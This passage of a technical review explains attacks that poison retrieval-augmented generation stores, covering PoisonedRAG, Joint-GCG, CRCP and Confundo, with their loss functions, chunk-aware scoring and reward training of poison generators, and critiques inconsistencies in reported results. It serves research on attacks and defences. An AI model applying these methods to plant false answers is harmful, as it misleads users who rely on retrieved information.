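# Learned poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, and defences against them

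## What must a planted text get past in a RAG system?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers questions by retrieving passages from a document store and having a language model write an answer from them. Developers build them because a language model on its own lacks information about events after its training, has gaps in specialised fields and sometimes produces made-up facts. The store may hold encyclopaedia articles, news reports, scraped web pages or a company's own files, and its owner can update it without retraining the model.

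That openness is also a weakness, because anyone who can get a few sentences into a source document can try to change what the system tells its users. Researchers call this poisoning. A poison text is text that an attacker plants in a source document to make the system answer a chosen question (the target question) with a false answer the attacker has picked (the target answer). Since 2025, some research groups have trained language models specifically to write poison texts. Such a model is a poison generator.

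A planted text goes through six steps before it reaches the user's screen, and it can fail at any of them. In an invented example, the Larkfield Clock Museum opens at 10:00 on Sundays, and an attacker adds two sentences to a 900-word local-history web page saying it opens at 13:00 that day. The target question is when the museum opens on Sundays, and the target answer is 13:00.

### From web page to answer

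*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides a RAG system's work into an offline phase, which prepares and stores documents, and an online phase, which runs whenever someone asks a question. Text extraction, chunking and indexing happen offline.

Extraction converts a web page, PDF or scan into plain text, usually with a record of the source address and title. A single extraction program may discard over 40% of a web page's recoverable text, according to research cited in *PIXELRAG* (2026), which proposes retrieving screenshots instead of text. With PDFs, the program has to work out the reading order from the position of text on the page and some rules of thumb, as *IntraGuard* (2026) describes for commercial chatbots. Poor extraction leaves passages out of order, loses headings and tables, and duplicates or drops text, according to *NovaLAD* (2026). Only some of the programs supported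 by *RAGit* (2026), a workbench for comparing extraction choices, can read scanned text or describe pictures. Extraction does not check whether a sentence is true. On the Larkfield page, it drops the sidebar and keeps the main column, including the planted sentences.

Chunking then cuts the text into short passages, which the system indexes separately. The limit on their length is usually set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 512 tokens as a typical limit, while Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, chose 128 after tuning their test system for accuracy. Chunking can separate a fact from its subject even when it deletes no words. If a boundary falls between the two planted sentences, one chunk ends with the museum's name and the next begins with a time of day, with nothing to show what the time refers to. Many pipelines let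 neighbouring chunks overlap to reduce this problem. The Larkfield system does so, and one of its chunks happens to hold both sentences.

Indexing makes each chunk searchable. For keyword search, the index records which words occur in the chunk and how often. For dense retrieval, an embedding model converts the chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors that lie close together. The store keeps the original wording, but the vector loses some of the information in it. In one common design, which *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls early chunking, the system averages the vectors of all the tokens in a chunk into one. The planted sentences make up 30 of their chunk's 100 words. The other 70 are about a tram line and pull the vector away from the subject of opening hours.

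The online phase begins when a visitor asks about Sunday opening. The retriever returns the top-k, the k passages that rank highest for the question. A dense retriever scores a chunk c against a question q as sim(f(q), f(c)), where f is the embedding model and sim measures how close two vectors are. Keyword retrieval, often with a formula called BM25, scores a chunk by how often the question's words appear in it, adjusted for length. Hybrid systems combine both. Retrieval discards nearly every passage. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented as the first attack of this kind, used one store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, of which the answering model saw five per question. The Larkfield system retrieves 20 chunks out of 40,000, and the planted one ranks sixth.

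Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that reorders or filters the candidates. It reads the question and passage together and matches them token by token, whereas the retriever compares vectors computed separately for each. In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) set up one target system to retrieve ten times as many candidates as it needed and let the reranker choose the final k. Rerankers score a passage highly when it is coherent by itself and directly answers the question, as Nie and colleagues explain, so a passage that is merely close to the question in vector space may be removed at this stage. In their tests, earlier attacks succeeded far less often once the researchers added chunking and reranking. The planted Larkfield chunk does state an opening time, and the reranker keeps it, ranked last of three.

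Finally, the answering model receives the question and the surviving passages and writes the answer, but it may not use every passage. Two of the three Larkfield passages, from the museum's own site and a tourist guide, give 10:00, while the planted one gives 13:00. The model answers 10:00, so the attack fails at this step.

### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues reduce this to two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the poison text to be among the top-k passages retrieved for the target question. The generation condition requires the text to lead the answering model to give the target answer.

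Their second condition is that a model given only the poison text as context should return the target answer. They reason that a text that works alone makes the target answer more likely when other passages are present, but it does not guarantee it. The Larkfield text would pass this test, since a model given only that text would say 13:00, yet the model still followed two other passages that agreed with each other.

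The conditions can also conflict. No text is closer to a question than the question itself, which contains no answer, while a text written purely to support the false answer may not resemble the question enough for the retriever to return it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each poison text from two parts, one for each condition, and they measured what happens when one part is missing. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, in a system that retrieved five passages:

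| What they planted | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Questions answered with the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The supporting text alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each draw on several articles, the supporting text alone succeeded every time, presumably because it already mentioned most of the things in the question. So the retrieval part matters more for some questions than for others.

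The retrieval condition looks simple because Zou and colleagues state it for a retriever that handles each text whole. In a system with chunking and a reranker, some fragment of the planted text must keep its meaning through extraction and chunking, rank among the candidates, and then keep its place when a different model scores it by different criteria.

### Measuring success

Two figures recur in this literature. The retrieval rate is the share of target questions for which the poison text is among the retrieved passages. The attack success rate is the share of target questions on which the attack reaches its stated goal. (The middle column above is neither: it counts places among the retrieved passages, whereas a retrieval rate counts questions.)

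An attack that plants a false fact usually counts as successful if the system's answer contains the target answer as a string of characters. This test is crude, because if the target is 13:00, a reply that the museum "opens at 10:00, not 13:00" would pass. Zou and colleagues also checked their results by hand and found that the two methods gave close results. With GPT-4 as the answering model, the success rate of their basic attack fell from 97% to 92%, and the largest gap in their comparison was eight percentage points. For a different goal, slanting answers on controversial topics, Hu and colleagues counted replies that a classifier labelled negative. With no poison in the store, 6% of one system's replies already met that standard, so a success rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

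The two rates are linked. Write r for the retrieval rate, s for the share of successes among questions where the system retrieved the poison text, and b for the share among the rest. Then

attack success rate = r × s + (1 − r) × b.

For false facts, b is usually close to zero, because a system rarely produces the attacker's particular wrong answer by accident. The retrieval rate is then effectively the upper limit on the success rate, and s determines how far below that limit the success rate falls. For example, if a hypothetical system retrieves the poison text for 95 of 100 questions and changes its answer on 38, the retrieval rate is 95% and the success rate is 38%.

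In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted one text per question, made by the *PoisonedRAG* method, before applying their own optimisation. On MS MARCO, a benchmark of Bing searches, one retriever returned the planted text for 98% of questions. The attack succeeded on 51% of questions with the model Llama3-8B and 49% with Qwen2-7B, so it failed on roughly half of the questions for which the text was retrieved.

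That success rate is far below the 91% that Zou and colleagues report on the same benchmark, probably because five planted texts can fill all five retrieved places and leave the answering model no genuine passages, while a single planted text sits among four genuine ones. The comparison is loose because the models also differ, but Lv and colleagues varied the number of planted texts within one set-up. On Natural Questions, with GLM4-9B as the answering model, the *PoisonedRAG* method succeeded on 48% of questions with three planted texts and on 35% with one. The number of planted texts is therefore one of the first things to check when interpreting a reported success rate.

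### How much the attacker can see

All of these studies assume the attacker can get text into the store. They differ in what else the attacker can do, and most assume one of three levels of access.

The weakest attacker has no access to the target system. In the main scenario of Hu and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the chunk size, the retriever or the answering model, cannot query the system, and can only prepare documents that the system will later take in. Such an attacker can practise on stand-in models for the unknown parts of the target.

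An attacker at the middle level can plant texts and ask questions. In Lv and colleagues' study, the attacker knows nothing about the system's components and learns only whether the target answer came back. Lv and colleagues concede that training on so little feedback typically takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting and asking, which could alert whoever monitors the system and may be impractical where the operator limits requests.

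At the highest level, the attacker knows the models' internals. Wang and colleagues give the attacker every parameter of both the retriever and the answering model, and also let the attacker see which passages the system retrieves. Access to the parameters is somewhat realistic, since many systems use public components; Zou and colleagues point to NVIDIA's ChatRTX, whose default retriever anyone can download. Seeing the retrieved passages matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues optimised their texts against passages made up by a language model instead of the real ones, success on MS MARCO fell from 94% to 62% with one retriever and from 87% to 41% with another. Success before optimisation was 51% and 31%, so most of the gain had come from knowing the real passages.

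The usual labels hide some of these differences. *PoisonedRAG* uses "black-box" for an attacker who cannot query the system, while *RIPRAG* uses it for one who queries the system constantly. Nie and colleagues call their main setting "white-box", but their attacker can see the internals only of stand-in models, not the target's.

### Three ways of making poison texts

The simplest method is to prompt an existing language model for a text that supports the target answer. The attacker then checks whether a model given only this text produces that answer, and tries again if it does not. Zou and colleagues needed between one and three requests per text on average. The method requires no access to the target system, so it does not test how well the text performs with a particular retriever or against a particular set of competing passages.

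Gradient optimisation works on one text at a time. A gradient, calculated from a model's parameters, shows how small changes to the input would raise or lower a score. A search program uses it to replace tokens repeatedly until the text scores well on retrieval, on producing the target answer, or, in *Joint-GCG*, on both together. The attacker needs the parameters of the target's models or of stand-ins, and must run a new search for each question, which took about 26 seconds per text in Zou and colleagues' version. Replacing tokens can also spoil the grammar. Lv and colleagues found that texts optimised on a stand-in retriever often did worse than plain prompted ones, with 22% success against 29% in one comparison. They blame both the mismatch between retrievers and the damaged prose.

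The third method uses fine-tuning by reward to train a poison generator. The generator writes many candidate texts, and a program scores each one on how well it does what the attacker wants. Training then makes the generator more likely to write texts like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write texts like the low-scoring ones.

The scores can come from stand-in models, as in *Confundo*, or from the target system's own answers, as in *RIPRAG*, so this method suits attackers at either of the two lower levels of access. Training takes a lot of resources up front, but it produces a model, rather than a single text, that can write for questions that weren't in its training data. When Hu and colleagues trained a generator on questions about news articles, its texts succeeded on 83% of the training questions and 74% of new ones from the same collection.

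## Why do earlier poison texts fail after chunking and reranking?

Researchers who designed poisoning attacks before 2026 generally assumed that a RAG system would index, retrieve and read each planted text whole. Nie and colleagues blame this assumption for the poor results of those attacks in systems that chunk documents and rerank the chunks. They use the term retrieval granularity mismatch for the difference between the whole document that the attacker tunes and the short passages that the system scores, and they describe two ways it makes an attack fail. A chunk boundary can split the planted claim, so no chunk contains all of it. A reranker can also drop a chunk that does not answer the question by itself.

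The paper's main test cases are PoisonedRAG, which puts the target question in front of a short supporting passage, and Joint-GCG, which adjusts a text token by token. The paper compares both with its own attack, CRCP (chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning), which is designed to avoid the two failures.

### How Joint-GCG tunes a text

Wang and colleagues start from a PoisonedRAG text and attach a short string of tokens that a search program may change. The program looks for the string that gives the lowest value of

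loss = (1 − α) × I × L_gen + α × L_ret.

L_ret is the negative cosine similarity between the question's vector and the planted text's vector, so it falls as the two move closer. L_gen is −log P, where P is the probability that the answering model assigns to the target answer given the question and the retrieved passages. The indicator I equals 1 when the planted text is among the top-k and 0 otherwise, because a text that never reaches the model cannot affect its answer.

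The weight α changes during the search, depending on how secure the planted text's place in the ranking is. In an invented example, the planted text scores 0.82 against the question, the best genuine passage scores 0.80, and neighbouring passages differ by 0.01 on average. The planted text therefore leads by two average gaps, so α = 1 − 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.12, and the program works mostly on the answer. If the planted text scored 0.79, it would trail by one gap, α would rise to about 0.73, and the program would work mostly on retrieval.

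In each round the program calculates the gradient of the loss, picks token replacements that look likely to lower it, recalculates the loss for each candidate and keeps the best one. The retriever and the answering model have different vocabularies and divide the same text into different tokens, so their gradients cannot be matched token by token. Wang and colleagues use the tokens that both vocabularies share to learn a mapping between them. They then spread the retriever's gradient over individual characters and average it over the characters in each of the answering model's tokens. Removing these steps lowered the success rate by at most about two percentage points, whereas removing the retrieval term, L_ret, lowered it by up to six.

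On Natural Questions, with the Contriever retriever, Joint-GCG's tuned texts succeeded on 92% of questions when Llama3-8B wrote the answers and 95% when Qwen2-7B did. An earlier gradient search that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison reached 72% and 70%. The retriever returned that search's texts for only 72% of questions, so the attack was already succeeding about as often as it could. Joint-GCG raised the retrieval rate to 99%.

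These tests used neither chunking nor a reranker, and no term in the loss scores part of a text. L_ret scores the planted text as a whole, so it doesn't favour strings that would still work after the text is split. The tuning is also specific to the models used. On MS MARCO, when Qwen2-7B wrote the answers, texts tuned with Llama3-8B succeeded on 41% of questions, compared with 92% for texts tuned with Qwen2-7B itself and 27% for untuned texts.

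### How a chunk boundary weakens a text

Chunking can separate the part of a PoisonedRAG text that gets it retrieved from the part that changes the answer. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues found that neither part alone worked as well as the two together. If a chunk boundary falls exactly between the two parts, the store contains both kinds of fragment, and the fragments meant to match the question may be retrieved instead of those that change the answer.

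Nie and colleagues measure the effect of cutting with what they call the signal retention rate. It divides the similarity between the question q and the best-matching chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document D:

signal retention rate = max s(q, c) / s(q, D),

where the maximum runs over all the chunks c of the document. Take a 40-word document claiming that the Larkfield Clock Museum opens at 13:00 on Sundays, and suppose that its similarity to the question about Sunday opening is 0.80. The system cuts it in two. The first chunk names the museum and scores 0.36, and the second gives the time and scores 0.28. The signal retention rate is 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45. (All these numbers are invented.) A rate of 1 would mean that the best chunk matches the question as well as the whole document did.

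Using 100 documents for Natural Questions and a chunk size of 128, Nie and colleagues found median rates of 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 for Joint-GCG and 0.81 for CRCP. They say rerankers reliably keep a chunk once its rate reaches 0.70, but they don't show how they arrived at that threshold. All the PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG documents fell below it, compared with 7% of the CRCP documents.

The rate doesn't account for how other chunks in the store score. In the invented example, the chunk that scores 0.36 will still reach the answering model if everything else in the store scores 0.30, but not if twenty genuine passages score 0.50. The rate can also exceed 1. If an attacker plants two sentences in a long page about local history, the chunk containing them may be much closer to the question than the whole page is.

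Some of the reported values are also hard to reconcile with how PoisonedRAG works. Zou and colleagues describe a text made of the question and a passage of about 30 words, perhaps 240 characters in total. Nie and colleagues measure chunks in characters, so a chunk of 128 holds about 20 words. The first chunk of a PoisonedRAG text would therefore usually contain the whole question and the start of the passage. That chunk should match the question about as well as the full text does, which would put the rate near 1 instead of 0.32. At 512 characters the full text fits into one chunk, so the rate should be 1 by definition, but the drop that Nie and colleagues report between the two sizes implies a median of about 0.71. They may have placed the texts inside longer documents, but they don't say so, and unrelated material around a planted text would normally raise the rate by lowering the whole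 document's similarity to the question.

Hu and colleagues also present evidence that chunking weakens earlier attacks. They argue that these attacks looked strong because researchers tested them on documents too short to need chunking. In a system with 128-token chunks and one planted text per question, the best of four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG, succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books when Llama3-8B answered. Some of those attacks did better with larger chunks. Both groups were presenting a rival attack, so neither was a neutral tester of the older ones, but they reached the same conclusion about chunking with different systems.

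How much chunking weakens an attack depends on the size of the chunks. Hu and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters, which is about the largest size that Nie and colleagues tried. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), which describes an attack on whole topics, used chunks of 512 tokens (around 2,000 characters) with an overlap of 128 tokens, following a recommendation for Microsoft's Azure AI Search. Chunking did not reduce that attack's success at all. Its shorter planted documents mostly fitted inside one chunk, and the overlap kept claims and supporting evidence together in the longer ones. Nie and colleagues mention no overlap, and their results at 128 characters describe a system that cuts text far more finely than the other two.

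### The measured collapse

To see what the whole pipeline does to an attack, Nie and colleagues compared success in a system that had only a retriever and an answering model with success in one that added chunking and a reranker. Success here means that the answer matches the attacker's target. These are the rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the answering model:

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
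|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The pattern holds for all six answering models and all three question sets tested. In the fuller system, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 12–17% of questions, Joint-GCG on 27–37%, and CRCP on 89–96%. The system's ordinary accuracy also recovered. GPT-4o correctly answered 40% of the Natural Questions set with PoisonedRAG texts in the store, close to the 45% it answered correctly with no poison.

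PoisonedRAG's success against the retriever-only system is a little less impressive than it looks. In that system, 88.2% of GPT-4o's answers counted as successes for the attacker, and 32.6% counted as correct. These figures add up to almost 121%, so if both cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers must have contained both the right answer and the wrong one. Such an answer might confuse a reader but would not necessarily convince them of the false claim.

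A more serious problem is that Nie and colleagues omit details needed to interpret the comparison. They do not give the number of planted texts per question, the number of passages retrieved, the number that survive reranking, or the chunk size behind the full-pipeline results. PoisonedRAG would do worse with one planted text than with several, even without a reranker. A separate set of CRCP results gives a clue to the chunk size. With GPT-4o on the same question set and early chunking, in which the system embeds each chunk separately, CRCP succeeded on 80% to 85% of questions with 128-character chunks and 89% to 94% with 512-character ones. The 92.2% in the table therefore fits only the largest chunks.

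If so, the signal retention rates at 128 characters and the success rates in the table describe different systems, and the retention rates do not explain the collapse well. At 512 characters, PoisonedRAG's implied median of 0.71 is just above the survival level of 0.70, so more than half of its texts should have passed the reranker, but the attack succeeded 13% of the time. Joint-GCG retained less of its signal than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than twice as often. Nie and colleagues do not give the older attacks' success rates at each chunk size, which would have directly tested the link between retention and success.

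CRCP's near-immunity also depends on the setting. The drop from 92.8% to 92.2% is small, but the attack loses about ten points with 128-character chunks and about twenty with late chunking. Late chunking embeds the whole document before dividing it, so each chunk's vector partly reflects the surrounding text. Nie and colleagues attribute the extra loss to this surrounding text, which dilutes what the attacker put in a single chunk.

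### How much of the loss comes from the reranker?

The comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Nie and colleagues also plot four configurations separately, but they say only that CRCP barely changes when discussing that plot.

Other researchers have found rerankers to be much less effective at stopping poisoned texts. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), a study of defences, reports that rerankers consistently gave poisoned passages high relevance scores because the passages contained a clear, though false, answer to the question. This happened so regularly that the researchers used it as a makeshift defence, discarding the passage the reranker placed first because it was the most likely to be poisoned. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) presents a different attack, whose texts reached the top ten results 84.6% of the time without a reranker. A small reranker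 cut this to 73.2%, and MonoT5, which Nie and colleagues also used, cut it to 68.4%. That is a loss of 16 points, whereas PoisonedRAG lost 75 points in the full pipeline. Hu and colleagues also saw little effect, though their reranker only reordered passages that the answering model was going to read anyway.

Nie and colleagues and *Through the Stealth Lens* both assume that rerankers give high scores to passages containing a clear answer, but they draw opposite conclusions. They could both be right if chunking splits the planted passages before reranking. A reranker scores an intact planted passage highly because it contains a short, direct answer. It is unlikely to rank half a passage, with the museum's name but no opening time, above a genuine page. On this reading, the reranker mainly amplifies the effect of splitting, and would give much less protection to systems with longer or overlapping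 chunks. But this doesn't explain a collapse in attack success at 512 characters, where a PoisonedRAG text should fit in one chunk.

Joint-GCG has an additional weakness at this stage because its search uses gradients from the retriever and the answering model but none from a reranker. The tokens it adds can make the prose less natural, and a reranker may penalise awkward wording that barely affects the vector. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the Joint-GCG text had a perplexity of about 95, while the average for the whole question set was 23. Even so, Joint-GCG survived the full pipeline better than PoisonedRAG, which suggests that awkward wording was not the main cause of failure.

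### What CRCP optimises

CRCP is also a gradient attack. Nie and colleagues first have GPT-4o draft a passage that leads to the target answer and makes sense by itself. A program then cuts the draft according to several possible chunk sizes, scores every resulting chunk, replaces tokens to raise the combined score, and repeats the process. The score has four terms:

score = λ₁ × retrieval + λ₂ × reranking + λ₃ × coherence − λ₄ × boundary change.

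The retrieval term is the similarity between a chunk and the question, averaged over the possible ways of cutting the document. The reranking term is the score a stand-in reranker gives the chunk. The boundary term is how much the chunk's similarity to the question changes when its edges shift by a random amount. This term has a minus sign, so the search favours text whose similarity stays steady wherever the cut falls. A chunk that is equally irrelevant at every position would also score well on steadiness, so the boundary term is useful only together with the retrieval term.

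The coherence term compares the vector of each word in the chunk with the vector of the question and takes the average. It measures how close the words are to the subject of the question rather than whether the sentences follow from one another, so its name is slightly misleading. A chunk that kept returning to that subject could score well even if its sentences were disconnected.

Finally, the program arranges the document as a series of passages that each make sense alone. A planted document may then yield several usable chunks, whereas a PoisonedRAG text yields one or two. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they gave every attack the same amount of planted text.

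The stand-in models must be of the same general type as the target's, but the attacker does not need to know the target's exact chunk size. If no suitable stand-in reranker is available, Nie and colleagues use one trained on MS MARCO. They say this works because texts transfer well between rerankers, but the table they cite compares versions of CRCP's score, not rerankers. A weaker form of the attack uses only the reranker's numerical scores, which an ordinary user of a RAG system would rarely see. CRCP also succeeded on 65% to 86% of questions when the system used one of four published defences.

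CRCP trains no poison generator, so it needs a new search for every new set of target questions. Like the trained generators, it simulates chunking in advance, so a text's score depends on how well its fragments perform.

### Contradictions in the ablation results

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. Nie and colleagues did this for the terms of CRCP's score, on Natural Questions with GPT-4o:

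| Version of CRCP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 92.2% |
| Without boundary term | 61.3% |
| Without reranking term | 55.8% |
| Without coherence term | 43.4% |
| Retrieval term only | 14.2% |

The last row supports their general argument, since a text tuned for retrieval alone does about as badly as PoisonedRAG in the same pipeline. The rest of their interpretation does not match the table. They write that removing the reranking term causes the most dramatic loss, and conclude that consistency with the reranker is the single most critical factor. In the table, removing the coherence term causes a larger loss, 49 points compared with 36, and the order is the same with LLaMA-2-7B. They also report losses of 19 points from removing the coherence term and 11 from removing the boundary term, where the table shows 49 and 31.

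A second experiment varies the weight of each term. Nie and colleagues say that CRCP's success rate stays above 91.5% for any reranking weight from 1 to 3. Averaged over two answering models, however, their figures are 92.7% at a weight of 2 and 92.2% at 3, but only 71.6% at 1, so the stable range seems to begin somewhere between 1 and 2. With the reranking term at a quarter of its usual weight, success with GPT-4o was 45.3%, lower than the 55.8% in the first experiment with no reranking term at all. A low weight could conceivably be worse than none, but Nie and colleagues do not mention the discrepancy. They also report success rates of 13% to 35% for the older attacks on the retriever-only system, but in their tables that range is for the full pipeline, and the retriever-only rates are above 80%.

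Some of these may be slips in writing up correct data. Whatever their cause, they make it unsafe to rely on any ranking of the four terms. By early October 2026, the paper appeared to have been neither corrected nor independently replicated.

Nie and colleagues never test the GPT-4o draft before the token search. They ask GPT-4o for a passage that stands alone and states the answer, qualities they think a reranker scores highly, so the draft might survive chunking and reranking without any tuning. The version tuned for retrieval alone presumably started from the same kind of draft and ended at 14.2%, so either the drafts were weak or the search made them worse. An easy test would be to run the untuned drafts and plain PoisonedRAG texts at one stated chunk size, first with chunking alone and then with a reranker added. This would show how much of CRCP's advantage comes from its four-part score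 and how much from a better first draft.

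## How is a poison generator trained on stand-in models?

Unlike CRCP, Confundo, a method from Hu and colleagues, does most of its computation in advance, by training a poison generator. The attacker has no access to the target system, so all training feedback comes from stand-in models.

Fine-tuning usually relies on examples of good output, but nobody has a collection of ideal poison texts. When Hu and colleagues prompted the small model Qwen3-0.6b to write poison texts without training it first, few of the texts worked, and larger models gave similar results. Training by reward needs no examples, only a program that can score what the model writes.

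### What the reward measures

The score for a poison text is a sum of four terms:

reward = retrieval + answer + rewording + fluency.

The retrieval term has two parts, because the attacker doesn't know whether the target uses keyword search or dense retrieval. The first part measures word overlap with a piece of the BM25 formula. Each word in the question adds

f / (f + K),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the poison text and K grows with the text's length. Ordinary BM25 also gives rare words more weight and compares a text's length with the average in the store. The attacker can't see the store, so Hu and colleagues leave out the rarity weights and use the average length of the question and the poison text instead. As a result, "on" counts for as much as "Larkfield". Repetition also brings diminishing returns. For a 10-word question and a 30-word text, the usual BM25 constants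 give a word 0.33 if it occurs once, 0.49 if it occurs twice and 0.59 if it occurs three times.

The second part is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the question and the text, averaged over three public embedding models. When Hu and colleagues trained with only one of these models, the attack improved mainly against systems that used that model for retrieval. Training with all three also improved the attack against retrievers not used in training.

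A poison text can closely resemble the question without changing the answer, so the answer term checks whether the answer changes. A stand-in answering model receives the question with the poison text as its only passage. The term is 1 if the reply contains the target answer as a string and 0 otherwise. For other goals, Hu and colleagues change this term and the generator's instruction. For slanted opinions, the term is 1 when a sentiment classifier labels the reply negative. For hallucinations, it is 1 when the reply's overlap with the correct answer is at most half on a standard measure of shared wording. A reply of "I don't know" would pass this test, so the reward alone does not ensure that the answering model makes anything up.

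The crude string test therefore affects training as well as the measured results, because a text earns the full point even if the reply mentions the target answer only to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) argue that attack success rates can hide this difference between mentioning a claim and endorsing it. Hu and colleagues mention that a language model could judge the replies instead, but keep the string test because earlier studies used it.

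The rewording term deals with users who phrase the question differently from how the attacker expected. Another language model writes several paraphrases of the target question, and the program averages the retrieval and answer scores over them. Without this term, a text could score well by copying the exact wording of one question. In tests with paraphrased questions, Confundo's success rate fell by 7%, while those of earlier attacks fell by 40–50%. Hu and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentage points or proportions. An attack that starts at 54% would end at 4–14% if they are percentage points and at 27–32% if they are proportions.

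The fluency term is the text's perplexity with a minus sign:

fluency = −exp(−average log-probability per word).

If a language model gives each word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20 and the fluency score is −20. The word-overlap score rewards repeating the question's vocabulary, which on its own could produce something close to a list of keywords. The fluency score penalizes such a list. Hu and colleagues cap the length rather than scoring it, and the resulting texts average 31 words.

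These terms have very different ranges. The answer term is 0 or 1, but perplexity can vary by dozens, so in a plain sum a drop in perplexity from 40 to 30 would count ten times as much as changing the answer. Before training, Hu and colleagues therefore have the untrained generator write sample texts and record the lowest and highest value of each term. They then rescale each term so that these two values become 0 and 1. If the sample perplexities ran from 10 to 60, a text with a perplexity of 20 would score 0.8 for fluency.

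### The fragment rule

The reward as described so far applies to a complete text, but chunking may cut the text in two. Hu and colleagues therefore cut it during training. A program splits each poison text at a random point, calculates the reward for both pieces, and gives the text the higher of the two scores:

score = max(reward of the beginning, reward of the end).

Suppose the generator has written two texts claiming that the Larkfield Clock Museum opens at 13:00 on Sundays. Text A makes the claim once, with the museum's name near the start and the time near the end. Text B briefly makes the whole claim in each half. The table gives invented scores for the beginning and the end after each cut, with the score that counts in bold.

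| | Uncut | Cut near the start | Cut in the middle | Cut near the end | Average score after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3.0 | 0.4 / **1.4** | **1.1** / 0.9 | **1.3** / 0.2 | 1.27 |
| Text B | 2.8 | 0.3 / **2.6** | **2.5** / 2.4 | **2.6** / 0.3 | 2.57 |

Text A scores higher when whole, so a generator trained without the fragment rule would learn to write more texts like A. With the rule, B scores about twice as much as A, because a single cut can break only one of B's two statements and leaves the other intact in its own piece.

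A cut near the start of text B leaves a few words that are worth almost nothing. Averaging the two pieces would penalise B for those words, whereas taking the maximum ignores them. The rule therefore favours texts in which either half is enough, without requiring every possible fragment to work.

One cut per text reasonably matches the system that Hu and colleagues attack. Their poison texts are about 40 tokens long and the system's chunks hold 128, so a chunk boundary can fall inside a text at most once. If chunks don't overlap, a text placed at random in a long page has about a 30% chance of being cut. The match is poorer for the smallest chunks that Nie and colleagues tested, which hold 128 characters. A 31-word text would sometimes be cut twice at that size, and two cuts can break both statements.

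### From scores to a trained generator

To train the generator on these scores, Hu and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for improving a language model's mathematical reasoning. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the question was. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO does without the second model. The generator writes several texts for the same question, and their average score serves as the expectation. Each text then gets an advantage:

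Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the score of text i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group.

In an invented example, four texts about the museum's opening time score 3.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0. Their average is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four texts for a harder question, about who built the museum's largest clock, score 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0. A score of 2.0 has no effect in the first group, but in the second it gives the highest advantage, 1.41.

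Training then raises the probability of the tokens in texts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in texts with a negative one. Every token in a text receives the same advantage, so a single text doesn't show which words affected its score. Wording that often appears in high-scoring texts becomes more likely only over many groups.

For each token, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β × KL.

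Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the text. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good token's probability beyond that range in one update brings no further gain. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, usually the model before training, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the model changes in response to a few scores that are high by chance.

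Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between narrow and wide spreads of scores. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 produce the same advantages as 3.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias, because the spread of a question's scores affects how much weight the question gets. In Confundo, it could matter when none of the texts for a question changes the answer. They all then score 0 on the answer term, and small differences in word overlap or fluency determine the update, with advantages as large as if the scores had differed widely.

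The same study describes a second bias, towards long outputs. GRPO averages over the tokens in each text, so each token of a bad text gets a smaller penalty when the text is long. Confundo caps text length, so this bias can have little effect.

When every text in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the training. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly with questions that are far too easy or hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent and relates the size of the update to the standard deviation of the group's scores. For a pure pass-or-fail score, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of texts that pass, so it is largest when half of them pass.

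If Confundo used only the answer term, an untrained generator that almost always failed would learn very little. The retrieval and fluency terms vary by degrees, so the generator can learn from them until a few of its texts start to change the answer. Hu and colleagues report that the total reward rose throughout training.

### The headline results

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues planted one text per question in a system that split documents into 128-token chunks and passed the three highest-ranked chunks to the answering model. The table shows the share of questions on which each attack succeeded.

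| Goal | Questions | Answering model | No poison | Best earlier attack | Confundo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen false answer | Harry Potter books | Llama3-8b | not given | 54% | 88% |
| A negative answer | Controversial topics (PROCON) | Qwen3-8b | 6% | 10% | 60% |
| A hallucinated answer | RAGTruth benchmark | Qwen3-8b | 6% | not given | 98% |
| A hallucinated answer | RAGTruth benchmark | Llama3-8b | 2% | not given | 95% |

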